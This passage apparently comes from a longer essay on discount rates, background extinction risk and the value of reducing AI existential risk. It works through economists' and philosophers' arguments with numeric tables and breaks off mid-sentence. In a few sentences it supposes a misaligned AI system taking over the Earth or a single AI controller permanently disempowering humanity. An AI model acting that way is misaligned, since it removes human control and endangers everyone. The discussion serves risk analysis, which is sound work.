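At a 3% annual discount rate, about 95% of the value of humanity's future falls within the next century. Extinction is then bad almost entirely because of what people now alive, their children and grandchildren would lose. At 0.0001%, half of the value lies more than 690,000 years away, which is over twice as long as our species has existed.

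The value of the future, V, is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth multiplies V by ten. At a rate of zero, V has no limit, because the sum counts infinitely many years in full. People who reject discounting altogether need another way to keep V finite. Bostrom assumed that humanity would last a billion years. Others rely on the yearly chance that some other disaster ends civilisation, which reduces the expected value of later years just as a discount rate would.

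The formula also assumes that v stays constant. If population growth or better lives made each year worth 0.05% more than the last, V at a 0.1% discount rate would be 2,000 instead of 1,000. If v grew at or above the discount rate, the sum would again have no limit.

### The break-even probability

The last column of the table answers a question about trade-offs. If people could avoid a risk of extinction only by accepting a certain loss of C world-years, how likely would extinction have to be for the exchange to be fair? The two are equally bad when p/ρ = C, or

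p = Cρ

A certain loss of one world-year is equivalent to 200 million people dying with 40 years of life left each. At a 3% discount rate, a risk of extinction has to reach 3% before it is as bad as that. At 0.0001%, one chance in a million is enough. Near-zero discounting lets small probabilities dominate because the break-even probability falls in proportion to the rate. For any risk above zero and any certain loss, there is a rate low enough for the risk to count for more.

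A policy has a break-even discount rate too. The example policy lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage point and costs 0.1 world-years. Its benefit is 0.001/ρ, which equals the cost when ρ is 1% a year. Someone who accepts the policy's other figures should support it at any rate below that and oppose it at any rate above.

### Why a rate for money is the wrong rate for lives

Rates of 3% or so are common in government, but they are mostly rates for money and the goods it buys. The standard account of where such a rate comes from goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, introduce his problem through two people who both end up poor. One does not mind when she consumes her wealth, and since it keeps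 growing she always puts off consuming it. The other cares only about the present, so he spends everything and borrows more. The best plan lies between them, and economists summarise it in what they call Ramsey's rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on goods, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If η is 1, a person who is twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra pound, and if η is 2, she benefits a quarter as much. The term ηg therefore discounts later goods because they will go to richer people. The term δ (delta) is pure time preference, which discounts later welfare only because it is later.

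The British government built its rate this way for many years. It took δ as 0.5%, η as 1 and growth as 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), written for the Treasury, the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom found that the growth figure came from the second half of the twentieth century and was too high. They recommended growth of 1.5% and an η of 1.25, kept δ at 0.5%, and subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. That gives 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and expert opinion. They then added 1% for the risk of an ordinary public project.

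The growth term should be left out of a calculation about lives, because a rich person gets less than a poor person from another pound but not from another year of life. The British guidance that Freeman and Groom reviewed therefore discounts health at 1.5%, which is the old 3.5% minus the 2% for growth. Freeman and Groom would abolish this separate rate. Officials would instead convert health into money, let the price of health rise as people get richer, and discount it like everything else. If that price rises by 2% a year, the rise cancels the growth term and the result hardly changes.

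Confusing the two rates would cause a much larger error if AI made the economy grow very fast. Suppose consumption per person grew by 20% a year. With η at 1.25 and δ at 0.5%, the discount rate on goods would be 25.5%, and $1,000 in twenty years would be worth about $11 today. That is reasonable, since people would be 38 times richer by then and would hardly notice $1,000. But an analyst who applied the same rate to lives would conclude that the death of 8 billion people in twenty years was no worse than the death of 85 million today. Discounted at δ alone, those deaths would be as bad as 7.2 billion deaths today. Fast growth might change v, by making later lives better or worse, but it gives no reason to discount those lives more steeply.

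The 3% row of the table is therefore right only for someone who thinks welfare itself loses 3% of its importance every year. The official British δ of 0.5% gives the future a value of 200 world-years, six times the value at 3%.

### The case against pure time preference

Many moral philosophers think δ should be zero. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when a person lives makes no difference to the value of her happiness. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it cuts a child. Discounted at 3% a year, her injury would count for about a twentieth as much as an identical injury today.

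Over longer periods, discounting gives results that are hard to accept. At a 3% annual rate, one death today is as bad as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now, compared with about 145 deaths at 1%.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that each reason people give for discounting is about something other than time. Later benefits may be less certain, money could earn interest in the meantime, or later people may be richer. Each of these should enter the calculation separately, because none of them changes by a fixed percentage a year. Some future people will be poorer than we are, and a rate based on the assumption that they are richer undervalues benefits to them.

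(Ramsey was less severe when he was not writing economics. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another remark of his, that the world will cool one day and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". He was talking about extinction.)

### The case for it

Economists who favour a positive δ often argue from how people behave. Almost everyone prefers a pleasure now to the same pleasure later, interest rates partly reflect that preference, and a democratic government arguably should not overrule it. But being impatient about your own life does not entitle you to be impatient about somebody else's, and the people most affected by discounting over long periods take no part in today's markets or elections. CETEx, a research centre, argued in its submission to the British review that δ should be zero because any higher figure favours the present generation in a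 way that is hard to justify morally.

A more troubling objection is that near-zero discounting demands implausibly large sacrifices from the present generation. If later people count as much as we do, and investment makes resources grow, then we ought to invest nearly everything. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that in a simple economy where capital earns 4% a year, with δ at 0.1% and η at 1, people should save 97.5% of what they produce.

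One reply is to raise η, because the beneficiaries of all this saving would be much richer than the savers. If η is 2, people in the same model should save about half. But raising η doesn't help in the case of extinction, because η does not appear in pv/ρ. People alive today have roughly 40 years of life left on average, or about 40 world-years in total. At a rate of 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000 world-years. The formula then implies that the present generation should give up everything that makes the rest of its life worth living, if it could do so without dying out, to lower the risk of extinction by a little over four percentage points.

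Parfit answered that there may be a limit to how much anyone can be morally required to sacrifice, and that if so, we should say that openly. A discount rate is a poor substitute for such a limit because it would justify ignoring a disaster in the far future even if we could prevent it with almost no sacrifice.

A third argument appeals to special ties. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whose work Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, extends this to whole generations. The next generation is collectively our children, and later ones are increasingly distant relatives. If it is reasonable for concern to fade with distance in the family, it may be reasonable for a society to discount. Mogensen accepts that distance in the family tree would matter here, not distance in time, so the argument can't fully justify pure time preference.

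The special-ties argument is the most natural of the three, but it does not justify a constant discount rate. If concern halved with every thirty-year generation, the rate would be 2.3% a year and V would be about 43. But few people care half as much about the fortieth generation as about the thirty-ninth, since both consist of strangers. Concern more plausibly falls for a while and then levels off. If it settles at a tenth of its initial level, the value of the future falls by at most a factor of ten, whereas raising the rate from 0.0001% to 3% cuts it by a factor of 30,000.

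Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive δ, partly on grounds of fairness. Later generations will probably be richer, so it is fair to leave them the main responsibility for helping the poor of their own time. This argument works well for poverty but badly for a catastrophe in our own century, because a richer later generation can't prevent it. They conclude that a preference for present welfare probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk, though people often assume it does.

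### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

Economists had this argument over climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. It set δ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance of extinction, with η at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus of Yale favoured cuts that started small and grew. He used a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives a rate of 5.5%. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

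Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate was far below the returns people get on investments, and that it gave the distant future absurdly high weight in present decisions. He imagined a fault in the climate that would take 0.1% off each year's consumption from 2200 onwards. Stern's assumptions would justify giving up more than half of one year's world consumption now to remove it. Nordhaus also thought η should be fairly high. Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor objected, in a passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, that an η of 3 would justify taking money from a rich person today to help someone with a fifth of her resources even if over 99% of it were lost, because an extra pound would be worth 125 (5³) times as much to the poorer person.

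Much of this disagreement is about the growth term, which is irrelevant to extinction. Using δ alone, the future is worth 1,000 world-years at Stern's rate and 67 at Nordhaus's, which still puts them on opposite sides of the example policy. Market returns can't settle which δ is right, because they reflect at most the sum of δ and the growth term. With 2% growth, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 also give 5.5%, so someone could accept Nordhaus's view of interest rates and still value the future at 1,000 world-years.

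Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommendation for the long-run discount rate on goods was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. They agreed less about δ, for which the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. The future is worth 200 world-years at the median rate and about 91 at the mean, while a rate of zero sets no limit on its value. The example policy passes at the median and narrowly fails at the mean.

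### When the rate itself is uncertain

Someone torn between 0.1% and 3% might be tempted to split the difference and use 1.55%, which gives a V of 65. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 why this is a mistake. What she should average is the value of the future at each rate:

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 33 = 517

The result is eight times as large because the 3% case soon adds little to the average. After 100 years, a benefit keeps 90% of its value at a discount rate of 0.1% and 5% at 3%. The average is 48%, equivalent to a single rate of 0.74%. After 1,000 years, the 3% case contributes practically nothing, and the equivalent single rate is 0.17%. That rate keeps falling towards 0.1%, the lowest rate considered.

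Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the result depends on the date at which one averages. If an investor instead averages what her money would grow to by the end of the period, the equivalent rate rises towards the highest possible rate. Economists have mostly sided with Weitzman since then, though they give different reasons.

The British government has used declining discount rates since 2003. Freeman and Groom support them, but when they re-estimated the decline from British consumption data for 1830 to 2025, they found it flatter than the existing schedule. The rate fell substantially, by 0.75 percentage points over a century, only when they included uncertainty about whether the economy might settle into a long period of slow growth. They warn that appraisals over very long periods are "hypersensitive" to the rate.

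Uncertainty about growth is uncertainty about a fact, so averaging over the possible growth rates is ordinary expected value reasoning. Uncertainty about δ is different, because no future observation will reveal how much later welfare matters. Some philosophers think we should still average, weighting each moral view by our confidence in it. Others think we should act on the view we find most convincing.

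Averaging the two views also requires a common unit, and the choice of unit greatly changes the result. The figure of 517 assumes that a world-year today is worth the same on both views. If instead a world-year a century from now is worth the same on both, the 3% view values the present about 19 times as highly as that later year, so it gets far more weight in any decision that involves a sacrifice now. The average stake then falls from 517 present world-years to about 86. If the common year is 500 years away, the stake is 33, and the 0.1% view has almost no effect. The present is the natural common unit, since both views presumably place the same value on saving a life today, but using it is a further assumption.

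Even with that assumption, the most extreme view largely determines the average. A person who is 99% sure that the rate is 3%, and gives 1% to a rate of 0.0001%, gets a V of about 10,000 world-years, nearly all of it from the view she thinks is almost certainly wrong. If the future has no end, any credence in a rate of zero makes V infinite. It may be more honest to report the result at each rate and say which rate the decision depends on. Freeman and Groom reject that for official appraisals, where they want one rate for each combination of risk level and time horizon. For projects that affect later generations, they would also publish the undiscounted benefits, so that people can argue about fairness separately.

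### The rates governments use

US agencies must assess regulations using discount rates of both 3% and 7%, under 2003 guidance known as Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version that had a default rate of 2%, as Environmental Defense Fund's *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards* reported. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the old one, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. The old circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. The rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and do not apply to regulation or public investment.

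The United Kingdom's headline discount rate was still 3.5% in February 2026, when HM Treasury issued its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. University of York (2026) reported on 5 November that the Chancellor had lowered the rate to 3% in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

Two of Freeman and Groom's proposals bear on AI. They recommended a discount rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75% after 75 years, for projects that protect society against severe disasters, such as pandemic preparations. They chose lower rates because the benefits of these projects come when people are poor and need help most. This reasoning would apply to a safeguard against an AI disaster that left survivors in poverty, but it applies less clearly to extinction, which would leave no survivors. For effects more than 125 years away, they proposed that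 officials analyse welfare directly instead of using standard rates.

Whether the example policy passes depends on which of these rates is used. The future is worth 14 world-years at 7%, 33 at 3%, and 67 at the 1.5% that Britain has used for health. The policy needs 100 world-years to pass, so it fails at all three rates. It passes easily at 0.5%, the figure for pure time preference used to build the British rate.

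## Do other extinction risks shrink the future that is at stake?

Other extinction risks lower V even for someone who values a year of life in 2300 as much as a year now, because there may be nobody alive in 2300. If an engineered plague would end civilisation in 2150 anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe in 2040 saves 110 years of civilisation rather than a billion.

### Survival odds work like a discount rate

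Suppose the chance that civilisation ends in any given year is h, and that h never changes. The chance that people are still here after t years is (1 − h)^t, so a year of life at that date counts for only that fraction of a year in the expected total. A discount rate shrinks later years in the same way, and if both apply, they roughly add up:

V ≈ v/(ρ + h)

The table gives V in world-years. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, and one of 0.1% per century is about 0.001% a year.

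| Discount rate on welfare | No other risk | Risk of 0.1% per century | Risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 33 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 310 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 91,000 | 450 |
| 0 | No limit | 100,000 | 450 |

At a discount rate of 3%, other risks hardly matter, because discounting has already removed most of what they threaten. Near zero they matter enormously. Lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% multiplies V by a thousand if nothing else endangers humanity, but by less than 1.5 if the risk stays at 20% per century. (Stern's 0.1% was itself an allowance for extinction, equivalent to a risk of about 10% per century.)

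450 world-years is still more than four times the 100 that the example policy needs. Without discounting, the extinction risk would have to reach about 1% a year, or 63% per century, before the policy was no longer worth its cost. High background risk therefore rules out astronomical estimates of V, but not the case for cheap precautions.

### The Simple Model

Toby Ord proposed a model that works in centuries, and Thorstad explores it in *High risk, low reward*. Every century is worth the same amount, v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

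v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

which is 4 centuries if r is 20% and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%. Thorstad uses 20% to represent the pessimists. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and people at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk gave a median of 19% for extinction by that date.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If each century is worth v, the policy is worth fv, whatever r is. At a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth removes 2 percentage points. Surviving this century is worth 5 centuries (this one plus an expected 4 more), so the policy is worth 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 centuries. At a risk of 2% per century, the same cut removes only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the policy is again worth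 0.1 centuries. Even a policy that eliminated this century's risk would gain only one century in expectation.

The pessimist's case for reducing risk is weaker still when the cut is measured in percentage points, because an absolute reduction of f is worth fv/r. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.5 centuries when the risk is 2% and 0.05 when it is 20%. The more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less she should value removing a percentage point of risk, because she expects a later catastrophe to cut short the future she has saved.

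Later centuries may be worth more than this one if they have more people or better lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, where the tenth century from now is worth 10 times the present one, and quadratic growth, where it is worth 100 times. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r under linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

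| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |

Growth adds the most expected value when extinction risk is low, because only a long-lived civilisation reaches the more valuable later centuries. But that growth may not happen. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. At 80 years each, 30 billion lives total 300 world-years, even with no extinction and no discounting. Nobody can forecast birth rates over centuries with much confidence, and the projection leaves out digital minds, but it illustrates that humanity's survival does not guarantee a huge future.

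### Two estimates recalculated

Bostrom valued a 10^-8 reduction in extinction risk at a hundred million lives, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. Thorstad objects that this confuses the risk per century with cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at some point in a long period. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A billion years is ten million centuries, and to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, humanity needs a risk below about two in a million in each century. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimists' figure for this century, and people alive today have little influence over most of those centuries.

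Subtracting 10^-8 from this century's risk alone gives a very different result. If the risk stays at 20% per century afterwards, survivors can expect 5 more centuries with a billion lives in each, so the reduction saves an expected 50 lives. If later risk is 0.1% per century, it saves 10,000. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million holds only if humanity is practically certain to last the full billion years once it survives this century.

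Thorstad does the same for an estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%, with a future population of 10 billion for a million years at stake. Using one of their methods, they put that risk at between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century, which gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds other risks, for a total of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumes that the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

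Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the two corrections turn the programme from excellent value into a borderline case. Charities that prevent malaria save a year of life for about $100. But another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods puts the biological risk at 0.5% to 2% per century, which lowers the cost to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, even with both corrections. That range of risk is more relevant to AI, because many estimates of AI risk are above 1%, although nobody knows whether $250 billion would buy a 1% reduction in it.

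### The time of perils

Reducing extinction risk this century is worth much more if the risk falls later. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and a policy removes one percentage point. If the risk stays at 20% per century, getting through this century is worth 5 centuries and the policy is worth 0.05 centuries. If the risk drops to 0.1% per century, getting through is worth 1,000 centuries and the policy is worth 10. The policy is 200 times as valuable in the second case, even though the risk this century is the same in both.

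The time of perils hypothesis, usually traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the idea that humanity is passing through a short period of high risk and will be safe afterward. Thorstad shows that it can support enormous values for reducing risk only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives his results, in centuries, for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

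| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the level of risk afterwards makes almost no difference, because civilisation would be very unlikely to survive that long. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who has that chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on surviving, but the second is almost certain to die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

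A constant high risk is a strong assumption too. At 20% per century, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of lasting another 5,000 years. Our species has lasted some 3,000 centuries, so the risk must have been low for most of them, and anyone who thinks it is high now must believe that it has changed abruptly at least once. Thorstad would reply that new technology caused the change and that more powerful technology is coming, which suggests that the risk will rise, so anyone who predicts a fall needs to explain what would cause it.

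### What could bring the risk down

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord lists virtues a civilisation could acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to quantify the benefit of unity. A country with 5% of the world's people that now cares only about its own citizens would protect twenty times as many people if it joined a world government. For India or China, with more than 15% each, the factor would be below seven. Even taking extinction twenty times as seriously would probably not be enough, because a hopeful pessimist needs the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds. The calculation is crude, since cooperating countries can do things none could do alone, such as enforcing a ban. Still, nobody has explained how better institutions would reduce the risk from 20% to 0.1% within a century or two.

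Leopold Aschenbrenner used a model of economic growth in 2020 to make a more precise argument. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. A sensible society therefore moves a growing share of its workers and research into safety. If safety spending is effective enough, the risk of extinction rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. First, in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, as it does with climate change, whereas the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Second, the result assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, but in practice every country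 would like the others to pay.

Space settlement would protect against supervolcanoes and asteroids, but these are a small part of extinction risk. Ord estimates the total natural risk at one in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a misaligned AI system able to take over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light, but establishing them is many centuries away at best.

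Bostrom suggested in 2014 that advanced AI could bring civilisation under the control of a single agent capable of managing every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated for the paper. It is the most important possibility for alignment failure, because the technology that creates the danger might also end it. Aligned systems could watch for engineered viruses, speed up vaccine research and catch reckless developers. But a single controller with nobody to challenge it, the arrangement best able to prevent extinction, could also permanently disempower humanity. If power stays divided, people keep more control, but many groups will have access to dangerous technology in every later century.

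### A modest credence in a safe future

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preventing a catastrophe can have enormous expected value even if humanity is unlikely to ever reach near-zero risk. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible and, if it is, only a 10% chance that humanity would reach it before another catastrophe struck. The value of preventing the first catastrophe is then 100 times smaller, but if the safe future could contain 10^52 people, the expected number is still 10^50.

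The reply also works with much smaller numbers. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century and gives 10% credence to a later risk of 0.1%. Removing one percentage point this century is then worth

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.045 centuries

which is about 20 times its value on the view she finds most likely. With 1% credence in the safe future, it is worth 0.15 centuries, still three times as much. Thorstad's doubts show at most that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. To defeat the reply, he would have to show that the hypothesis is extremely improbable, and he doesn't claim to.

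Uncertainty about a constant risk has the same effect. Suppose someone considers every value of r from 0 to 100% equally likely. She should put the chance of extinction this century at 1/2. If humanity survives, that is evidence that r is low, so the chance falls to 1/3 for the next century, 1/4 for the one after, and so on. The expected number of centuries ahead is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, even though she thinks extinction within a century is as likely as not.

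The reply requires an extra assumption, as a commenter on *Contra Thorstad* points out. The original argument required only a dangerous technology and a large future population. The repaired one also requires that the technology, if people handle it well, would eliminate almost all other risks. Somebody who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept that. Relying on a 10% chance of a safe future is also very different from relying on a one in a trillion chance, where the answer depends mainly on how extravagant a future the author can imagine. The post goes on to argue that even a one in a trillion chance of exponentially growing numbers of happy minds would raise the expected population far above 10^52.

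### Influence that fades

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) examined how heavily the argument relies on such futures. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compared two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

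The benefit of the research lasts only until something cancels it. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event, and a later extinction from another cause is the clearest example. If these events arrive at a constant yearly rate, the chance that the research still makes a difference shrinks exponentially. But he also assumes that after a thousand years people begin to settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time.

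Thorstad reports that in this model the research is better than public health if the yearly rate is below 0.0135%, or about 1.3% per century. He then slows the expansion, arguing that settlers would take about a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on. This lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century. At Tarsney's original threshold, public health is now 500 times better than the research.

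With growth this fast, the value of the settled stars is roughly proportional to 1/rate⁴, so low estimates of the rate dominate the average. Dividing the rate by ten multiplies that value by 10,000. Someone who gives 1% credence to the lower rate and 99% to the higher one therefore gets about a hundred times as much expected value from the lower rate. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for a person who simply maximises expected value and does not mind acting on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities.

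### Is alignment failure a one-off danger?

The risk of alignment failure could be limited to one transition, the arrival of the first systems more capable than people. If those systems are aligned, they might check their successors better than people can and stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. The risk could also recur, because a fault could enter whenever one generation of models helps to build the next, and someone could still build a dangerous system from scratch in later centuries.

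Suppose the risk of extinction from alignment failure is 10% this century, and the total extinction risk is 0.1% per century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point then adds 10 centuries to the expected future. If the risk from alignment failure is instead 10% in every century, the same reduction adds only 0.1 centuries, and lowering the risk to 9% in every century adds about 1.1. A method that permanently removed the risk, leaving only 0.1% per century from other causes, would lengthen the expected future from 9 centuries to 999. If the danger recurs, temporary fixes are therefore worth little, but a solution that later generations can keep using is worth even more than if the danger were limited to this century.

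*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán for the research group Rethink Priorities, models a future with two "great filters", periods of high risk that are each followed by safer times. Adding the second filter reduced the value of lowering the risk in the first by only about a fifth to a quarter. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the second filter is to end civilisation. A one-in-five chance removes roughly a fifth of the expected value of the future beyond it, while a nine-in-ten chance would remove about nine-tenths.

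The report also measures time in years instead of centuries, which matters for AI because many safeguards would not last a century. In one example, the risk is 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 world-years. Muñoz Morán contrasts a law restricting AI computing power, which a new government might repeal within five years, with an asteroid shield that could work for millennia. In his time of perils case, making a small reduction last 50 years instead of one multiplies its value by 50. Extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, because the dangerous period ends after the first century. He doubts that many measures would work for longer than 50 years.

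### Why p and V belong together

Worlds with a high risk of catastrophe tend to have short futures, so it can be misleading to estimate p and V separately, for example by asking AI researchers for p and demographers for V. Thorstad criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie for this reason, because they do something similar.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the dangerous one, alignment failure has a 30% chance this century and the total risk stays at 20% per century, so getting through is worth 5 centuries. In the safe one, alignment failure has a 1% chance and the later risk is 0.1%, so getting through is worth 1,000. The average p is 15.5% and the average V is 502.5, which multiply to an expected loss of about 78 centuries. The correct calculation multiplies within each world and then averages:

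0.5 × (30% × 5) + 0.5 × (1% × 1,000) = 5.75 centuries

Estimating p and V separately overstated the loss by a factor of more than 13, because it combined the high probability from the dangerous world with the long future from the safe one.

For AI, multiplying the averages could also understate the expected loss. If AI is extremely powerful, a misaligned system is more likely to take over, but an aligned one is more likely to end the time of perils. If we swap the futures in the example, so that the world with a 30% risk has 1,000 centuries ahead of it and the world with a 1% risk has 5, the expected loss is 150 centuries, about twice the result of multiplying the averages. Anyone who gives a single p and a single V should therefore say whether both describe the same world.

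### Does acknowledging the danger weaken the will to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who recognise a high risk of extinction have less reason to invest in avoiding it. The people in their model have no pure time preference and discount the future only because they might not live to see it. A purely selfish person treats her own death and human extinction alike, since either would stop her from enjoying her savings. A person who cares about her descendants worries less about her own death, because her children will enjoy her savings, but extinction would kill them too. If the population is constant and she cares about her descendants as much as herself, her discount rate equals the risk of extinction. When she raises her estimate of that risk, she becomes more impatient, and investments that pay off later appeal to her less.

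The argument is sound for most investments, but the risk in the model is fixed, and nobody can spend anything to reduce it. Suppose instead that people can reduce the risk, and they discover that this century's risk is 20% rather than 10%, while the later risk is still 0.1% per century. A programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 20 centuries instead of 10. A programme that removes one percentage point is still worth 10. The higher risk does not weaken the case for either programme.

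The paradox reappears if we learn that the risk is higher in every century. When the risk rises from 10% to 20% per century, the value of removing one percentage point this century falls from 0.1 centuries to 0.05. The paradox also applies to slow forms of prevention. If a research programme needs 50 years to produce a safeguard, a risk of 20% per century means an 11% chance that humanity goes extinct before the safeguard is ready.

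Growiec and Prettner accept that people would still approve a measure they believed would lower the risk, and call this the only exception. But AI policy measures are meant to lower the risk, so the exception is the normal case for them. The paradox also can't explain why governments spend so little on prevention now. A risk can make people impatient only if they take it into account, and Growiec and Prettner say that politicians behave as if the risk of extinction were close to zero.

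## Is heavy spending on AI risk justified without counting future generations?

Extinction would take about 40 world-years from the people alive today. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, that loss is roughly the whole of V. The example policy then fails, because its 0.1 percentage point cut in risk is worth 0.04 world-years and the policy uses up 0.1. But 0.1 world-years is about five weeks of life from everyone alive, and governments rarely consider policies that demand so much. Judging more ordinary programmes means putting years of life and money on the same scale.

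### The value of a statistical life

Governments already do this when they decide whether to pay for a safer road. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death, and derive it from small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying that year. On average, the added risk will kill one of them that year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million, although none of them has agreed to die for that amount.

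Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for a book on longtermism, reports that US agencies rely mainly on wages of this kind. European agencies more often ask people what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the $10 million figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

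1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head (about $86,000). This is less strange than it looks, because the $100,000 protects perhaps 40 years of life and GDP is the income of one year. Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. It is, however, the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

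In these terms, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage point is worth $10,000 a person. The example policy costs $25,000 a person if a year of life is worth $250,000, which is $10 million spread over 40 years. A policy with the same effect would be justified at any cost below $10,000 a person, or $3.3 trillion for the 330 million people in the United States. A $33 billion programme would need to lower the risk by only 0.001 percentage point, or one in 100,000. The benefit to living Americans alone can therefore justify very large sums, provided that the money has some effect.

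### Jones's model

To bring in the effect of the money, Jones imagines a typical consumer who divides her income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it does not. The probability that it does, p(x), is lower the more people have spent. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × L

where u(c) is her benefit from consuming c and L is the present value to her of the rest of her life once the danger has passed. At the best x, one more dollar would do her as much good in consumption as in improving her chance of survival. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, this condition becomes

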